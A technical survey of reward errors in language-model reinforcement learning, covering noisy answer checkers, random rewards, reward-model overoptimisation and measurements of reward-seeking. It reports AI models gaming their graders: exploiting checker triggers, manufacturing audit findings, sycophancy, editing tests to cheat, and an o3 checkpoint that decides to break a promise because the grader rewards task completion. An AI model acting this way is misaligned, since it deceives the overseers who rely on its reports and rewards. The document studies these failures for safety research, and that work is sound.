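Developers can avoid human disagreement on mathematics and programming tasks by having a program check each answer. But a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and a weak set of tests may accept faulty code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors.

A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a right one. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

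J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If these errors are random, the expected policy gradient is J times what it would be with a perfect checker. In the A, B, C example, error rates of 20% make J = 0.6 and shrink the average update from (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09) to (−0.036, −0.018, +0.054). The direction stays the same, but the variance of each sample rises from 0.094 to 0.120. The trainer therefore needs about 3.6 times as many samples to get the same signal-to-noise ratio. Subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by J restores the size of the average update, just as rDPO restores the fitted gap, but it also magnifies the noise.

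On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50. These rates depend heavily on how the checker is set up. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms.

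Training can work despite a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, so J alone doesn't predict the result.

The distribution of the flips also matters. In another experiment, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. If the checker rejects all eight right answers in a group, the group causes no update. If it rejects only one of the eight, that answer gets a large penalty, an advantage of about −2.6.

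### Rewards from a coin toss

When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and the expected policy gradient is zero. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* that such a reward can improve a model's test results. They gave every answer a reward of 1 with probability ½, regardless of its content. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so the information about correctness added only 7.7 points.

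Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of training. A typical limit is 20%. A token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so the upper limit never restricts it. The lower limit restricts both tokens. Random updates can therefore make common tokens more common on average. Qwen often writes Python code to work through a problem, although it can't run the code. With spurious rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

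The switch to code can't explain the whole gain. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without code 28.0%, for an overall accuracy of about 49.4%. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points.

Memorisation offers another explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore attributes the gain to test problems in Qwen's training data. The paper also reports that the prompt format lowered Qwen's score before training, so part of the gain may come from getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

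Neither explanation has settled the matter. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are and carries little useful information. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which Qwen's memory of the test can't explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests the broader condition that the starting model must already be able to produce useful behaviour from the prompt. Some random updates may then reinforce that behaviour.

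Most of these explanations involve abilities or answers the model already had. A rise in Qwen's mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works, unless the researchers also train with random rewards for comparison. This affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### When the policy can find the error

Random errors average out because the policy can't do anything to make them more likely. A systematic error may not average out, because the policy might be able to cause it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, as training reinforced the word instead of correct arithmetic. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it, because the advantage was too small.

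The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the policy produced it at the start. A rare error can therefore be disastrous if the policy already uses the phrase that triggers it, but harmless if the policy never writes the trigger. With one language model as judge, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

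Other systematic errors cause only limited damage. Weak tests for short programs raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. Wrong reference answers in mathematics, taken from a model's own mistakes, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. False negatives can also change how a policy answers, as when a checker rejected correct answers written in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

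A checker's error rates before training may not predict its error rates later, because they depend on the answers it receives. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a checker that had no reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a stronger model's. A policy that improves during training may therefore make mistakes that the checker is worse at catching, and a policy that learns to exploit the checker will make them more often.

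## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard?

A reward model can match human judgements on nearly all the answers in its dataset and still be badly wrong about the answers a policy produces after being trained to maximise its reward.

In supervised learning, the trainer sets aside some labelled examples and measures the loss on them. This held-out loss estimates how well the model will do in use, as long as users' inputs resemble the training data. If the model starts to memorise its training examples, the held-out loss rises and the trainer can stop training.

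A reward model has a held-out test too, but the test pairs come from the same sources as the training pairs, and training a policy changes which answers the reward model has to score. The policy moves towards answers that score highly, some because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them. If training goes on long enough, the learned reward may keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

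### How much of the winning score is error?

Suppose a trainer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the error averages zero over all answers. It doesn't average zero over the winners:

| Answers sampled | Winner's score | True quality | Error | True quality with a rare fault |
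|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality and error contribute to the winning answer's score in proportion to their variances. However many answers the trainer samples, error makes up half of that score if the two variances are equal, and a fifth if the error has half the standard deviation of the quality.

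These errors make the scores too high, but the true quality in the third column still rises with every increase in n. Quality falls only if the errors are especially large among the top scores. The last column adds such an error. One answer in 1,000 is now a long ramble with a true quality of −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. A sample of 16 answers rarely includes a ramble, so the error has little effect. A sample of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and a ramble then always gets the highest score and is selected.

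A test on held-out pairs would probably miss this fault, because only about one pair in 500 would include a ramble.

### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring overoptimisation takes far more judgments than researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced people with a reward model with six billion parameters. Its score, the *gold reward*, stood for what people want. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

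They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers from an unchanged policy. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

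R is the gain in gold reward, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the second returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from the same proxy. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies.

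The most surprising result is that the KL penalty RLHF subtracts from the reward had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable extra gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

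KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the learned reward nor the true one. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be applied to another.

The gold reward is correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the error that arises when real labels differ from what people want. A policy can exploit that error as well.

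### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, it often peaked after the model had trained on only a quarter of the dataset.

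They also tested two similar methods, SLiC and IPO. SLiC stops widening the gap between two answers once it is large enough, and behaved much like DPO. IPO trains towards a gap of a fixed size and was less prone to overoptimisation, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but the best-of-n formula fits about equally well, so the fit gives little evidence about which process is at work.

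As with the DPO failures described earlier, part of the explanation is that many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues showed this on a toy task by training a small network on a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

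Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons had no clear relationship with the policy's win rate. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that ordinary reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, so held-out tests may be more informative for those models. Neither result justifies using held-out accuracy to decide how far to optimise.

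### Longer and longer answers

Length is the most familiar example of a feature that reward models overrate. Suppose the answers in a dataset have between 50 and 200 words, and people prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. A reward model could fit these judgments well by adding a little reward for every word. The data would not show that the benefit stops at, say, 250 words, so a policy could get more reward by writing 800. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

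Length may also correlate with quality only because well-informed writers have more to say. The policy can then earn more reward by adding words that contribute no information and don't improve the answer.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implied reward could be explained by response length alone. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and when the policy had moved only a short way from its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features first.

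Subtracting a penalty for length addresses only one feature that the reward overrates, and the policy can still find others. In their experiments, the penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The penalised model had a higher win rate after correction for length, but that win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

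Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, based on a model that treats training as picking from a long list of possible answers.

Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes an answer relevant with probability p. The trainer has M comparisons between answers, and chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or which answers a prompt would make relevant. The starting policy picks a relevant answer blindly, and the trained policy uses the comparisons to pick a better one while keeping its KL divergence within a budget K. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

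σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of the relevant answers that appear in the data. Let Z be how far that best answer is above the mean, or zero if none is above it. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × distance from the mean) over those answers. Each term in this sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), a standard property of the normal distribution, so

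E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) / t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) / σ, which gives the data part of the bound.

The KL part uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity under a new policy is at most the KL divergence K from the old policy plus the logarithm of the average exponential of that quantity under the old policy. Applying this to t times the deviation from the old mean, then dividing by t, bounds the increase in the mean by K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2K).

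With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 4.17 standard deviations above the starting policy. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.69, and doubling it to 8.34 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. The bound also suggests capping the KL budget at log(1 + 2pM), because a larger budget can't raise the ceiling. This cap is 8.7 with 300,000 comparisons and 11.0 with 3 million.

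A trainer may not get close to this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues show that the formula has the right form by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. With 300,000 comparisons, this method ranks 774 answers, of which about eight are relevant to any one prompt. The best of eight random draws is only about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With 3 million comparisons, the figure is about 1.9. The two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other only when the numbers are much larger.

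### Testing the formula

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The policy, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired these answers into 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, increasing the optimisation until the gold reward peaked.

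They then fitted a straight line between the peak reward and four functions of M. The table gives the share of the variation that each function explained with best-of-n sampling:

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

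In the noisy runs, random errors following the Bradley–Terry model changed about a third of the labels. Reweighting the answers by an exponential of their proxy score, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, gave similar results.

There is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related over this range. The difference in their predictive accuracy was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies, which were trained on exact labels.

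The theorem also doesn't fully explain the experiment. It assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. All the test prompts were new, so the training pairs included none of the answers the proxy had to rank. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but they don't measure it. The gold rewards also weren't quite normally distributed. Nobody trained a policy, since both methods only selected or reweighted existing answers.

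The theorem also doesn't imply that the gold reward will fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder may stop raising the gold reward but can't lower it on average. The fall must come from proxies that overrate some answers.

### An accurate fit and a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a fitted reward can converge to the truth while the policy that trusts it stays bad. Their counterexample has four answers and two features that matter. In terms of summaries, suppose an invented fact costs 1 unit of reward and a mention of the beach adds 0.1:

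| Summary | Invented fact? | Mentions the beach? | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the dataset's n comparisons are between A and B. The last is between B and C, and it is the only one that tests the effect of an invented fact. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge wrongly prefers B in that comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted reward favours invented facts, and the policy picks A or B instead of D. Averaged over the judge's possible answers, the policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.1, however many comparisons of A and B are added.

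The fitted reward still converges by the theory's measure, which weights each error by how often the comparisons test it. A mistake about invented facts affects one comparison in n, so its weight approaches zero as n grows. A held-out test on pairs from the same source would also show almost no error.

A *pessimistic* policy avoids the mistake. It considers every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well, not just the best-fitting one, and values each choice at the lowest reward any of them gives it. One comparison can't rule out that invented facts are terrible, so A and B get low values. The difference between D and C depends only on the beach, which n − 1 comparisons test, so D keeps nearly its full value and the policy picks it. The shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

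This guarantee depends on coverage, meaning that the comparisons must test whatever distinguishes the best answer from a reference answer, such as C here. If people had strongly preferred answers with invented facts, the pessimistic policy would have failed to choose them.

Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough version of pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to familiar text. But the penalty depends on how likely the starting policy was to write an answer, not on how well the comparisons test that answer's features. The starting policy may often write a kind of answer that judges have hardly compared. This may partly explain why the penalty did no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

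### Lowering the score of uncertain answers

To apply pessimism to a language model, the trainer needs a measure of how uncertain each score is. A common method is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for combining their scores. It replaces the reward r with

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

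where the average is over the reward models and β is the price of KL divergence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this equals their mean minus their variance divided by 2β. With a very large β the rule becomes the plain average, and with a very small one it becomes the lowest score. Researchers had used all three versions before, without a common justification.

The exact rule and the normal approximation can give very different results. Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 2 and two others give it −1, perhaps because only those two penalise an invented fact. The mean is 1.4. With β = 1, the exact rule gives 0.43 and the approximation gives 0.6. With β = 0.1, the exact rule gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −6.6, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small groups of models, because the exact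 rule is sensitive to outliers. But the approximation depends on the estimated variance, which typically has an error of about 71% with five models.

Pessimism also helps only if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. Hahami and colleagues note that training an ordinary reward model on forced choices loses the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% one, which makes the model's uncertainty less reliable. They suggest collecting people's confidence as well as their choices.

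Other methods use unfamiliarity as a sign of uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representation is far from those of the SFT model's answers, and shows that this is a form of pessimism. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n sampling and proves that it improves on picking the highest-scoring answer. The proof covers a simplified setting that isn't meant to model language realistically. Both methods risk penalising an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

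### Averaging several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they make independently, but not those they share. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the answer chosen using one reward model had a true quality of 1.77. Using ten models with independent errors would raise this to 2.39 on average. If half of each model's error variance is shared by all of them, ten models would raise it only to 2.01, and an unlimited number only to 2.05.

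*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves in general that, as the group grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the average reward model. This is the right policy only if the errors average out to zero. Developers often build the group by fine-tuning the same base model several times on similar data, so shared errors are likely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a shared error doesn't affect selection if every model overrates all the answers to a prompt equally, but if every model overrates long answers, averaging doesn't make this any harder for a policy to exploit. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which groups worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training.

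In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on school-level word problems using other models' judgments of its solutions, without access to the correct answers. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one. Accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the reward from the whole group kept rising. The model had apparently found ways of writing that all the evaluators rated highly.

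### Collecting new comparisons

New comparisons address the cause of the problem more directly, because people judge answers written by the current policy. If the policy has started to ramble, they see it, and the next reward model can learn to score rambling lower. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the gold reward. Each extra round would add less than the one before. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

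*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF using a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, but it limits how much the policy can improve. A policy that continues from the previous round can keep behaviour it learned from an earlier, worse reward model.

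Repairing a faulty reward may take fewer judgments than learning a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) removed vehicle speed, the main measure of traffic flow, from the reward in a traffic simulation. One round of new preferences was enough to repair the reward. In a pandemic simulation where the penalty for critical cases was 20 times too low, repair also needed less data than learning a reward from scratch. These simulations have far simpler rewards than a language model needs, and it is not yet known how well the method transfers.

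### Checking against something the policy didn't train on

Replacing the learned reward with a program that checks answers removes the reward model's errors, but the checker can make errors of its own. A policy can learn to trigger those too, as in the arithmetic experiment with the word "python".

A checker is also useful when it plays no part in training. In the experiment with several evaluators, the researchers could see accuracy falling only because the word problems had known answers. Judging by the reward alone, they would have seen steady progress. A trainer with such a check can stop when accuracy peaks, although the check doesn't raise that peak.

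For summaries or advice there is usually no such program, so the trainer has to ask people to judge each new version of the policy. With 400 judgments per version, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a collapse, but a decline of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

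## Does the model learn the task or learn to satisfy its grader?

Asking people to judge a policy's latest answers can show whether the answers have got worse, but not why the policy gives good ones. Even if every reward in training is accurate, the policy may learn a different aim from the one its developers intended, as long as both aims earn the same rewards.

### Wrong rewards and wrong aims

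Sometimes the reward scores the wrong thing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation separately. One reward measured how concerning the findings looked, and another marked the auditor right or wrong on models with a planted behaviour. With both rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, although the researchers also had to include harmless models to keep false alarms low.

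A policy can also learn the wrong aim even when the reward is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

A careful reader could catch the auditor's invented findings. But nobody could tell from the coin agent's scores whether it had learned to collect the coin or just to run right, since running right collected the coin every time. Someone has to move the coin to find out which aim the agent had learned.

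Training on labels can fail in the same way. Højmark and colleagues also mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of learning to recognise signs of the disease. The hospital predicted the labels in the training data well enough.

### Preferring agreement to truth

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Training on comparisons can encourage it, because the person choosing between two answers may prefer the one that agrees with them.

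In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. They then wrote prompts in which a user states a common misconception, and used them to test the reward model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. The reward model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a fuller, more helpful correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher about 45% of the time. People also sometimes chose the sycophantic answer.

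Sycophancy could arise even if judges always preferred the true answer. Suppose users state an opinion in 100 prompts and are right in 95 of them. A reward model that only rewards agreement with the user would match the judges on 95 of the 100 comparisons. That is far better than most reward models do on real data, so a held-out test would give no cause for concern.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that their model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Wei, Huang and colleagues report in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023) that supervised training on instructions made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic. They reduced the problem with further supervised training on examples where the user's stated opinion was unrelated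 to the correct label.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. According to the company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from the usual tests and a trial with users had looked good. OpenAI reported that later training reduced the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, on prompts designed to elicit them.

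A lower rate of flattery is good for users whatever the cause. The model may have learned to put the truth first, or it may have learned that graders now penalise flattery. Both lessons would produce the same behaviour wherever the model expects graders to check for flattery.

### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues call a model a *reward-seeker* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model has absorbed and acts on. Reward-seeking varies in degree, and a model may do it in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

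Some models write openly about their graders while reasoning, but reading that reasoning won't reveal every action aimed at the grader. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two saved copies (*checkpoints*) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions must have come without any written mention.

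The obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models may recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it identified the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented news articles, memos, transcripts and papers, all written as if some claim were true. In related work, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits known biases in reward models and hides this, so that others can test whether audits detect such an aim.

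Giving a model one new belief about its grader isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please that grader. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the model starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. A similar inference occurred in an early trial, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using comprehensions.

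The solution was to set the grader against somebody else:

1. One copy of the model reads documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, a longer way to build the same list.
2. A second copy reads documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers measure how often each uses comprehensions.

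The difference is the *grader gap*, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, write as

rate(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where f is the coding style. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

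### From early to late in one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single o3 reinforcement learning run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing each conflict in both directions required 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint.

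Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints on average sided more with the grader, no matter which other authority the grader conflicted with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but it was small on two of the four main sets of tasks, where the evidence was mixed.

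Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
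|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87% rate before it read any of these documents, so reading that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made little difference. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty, however, nearly eliminated the lying. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests that an honest answer would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it.

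In a second test, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom the last two were trained to please on all four sets of tasks. The user-pleasing model favoured users over the grader on short Python problems, but leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which had preferred the grader at the start.

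They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

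The o3 result comes from one training run, without the safety training a released model would get, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in other ways, and differences between the two sets of documents could make one authority more persuasive. Such differences affect the size of a gap more than its growth between checkpoints, since every checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same documents.

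*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently tested the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such growth. Olmo may have had too little of the right kind of training to become a reward-seeker. Alternatively, the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and they warn that ineffective documents could explain a null result on a new model. With one positive result and one null result, it is still unclear how common reward-seeking is.

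A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may treat approval as the goal, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several related aims that training would favour, and that these aims carry different risks. Whether any of them will arise is far from certain.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

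More varied training is the usual remedy for an agent that has learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. If the coin appears in a different place each time, running right no longer earns the reward. Variety removes simple wrong aims like this, but it doesn't remove the aim of doing what the grader rewards, because that aim earns just as much as trying to collect the coin, wherever the coin is.

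*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Arguments about why traits spread during training have so far been mostly qualitative. In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues presented Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes it as a shared way to test such arguments.

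A rough calculation with the policy gradient shows how variety in training environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on E environments. In each, it can succeed with a trick that works only there, or with a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Both are rare at first. The expected update to a strategy's logit is proportional to its probability p, and so is the change in p per unit change in the logit, so p grows at a rate proportional to p². It grows very slowly at first and then suddenly, after a number of updates proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability.

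Every update can strengthen the general habit, while only one in E strengthens any particular trick. The habit therefore takes off first if

1/p(habit) < E/p(trick), or E > p(trick)/p(habit)

If the model tries the local trick once in 100 attempts and the general habit once in 10,000, it learns the general habit first when there are more than 100 environments. With fewer, it learns each environment's trick first, and the habit then brings no additional reward.

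The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. When initial likelihood and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line, and the inequality above also gives a straight line.

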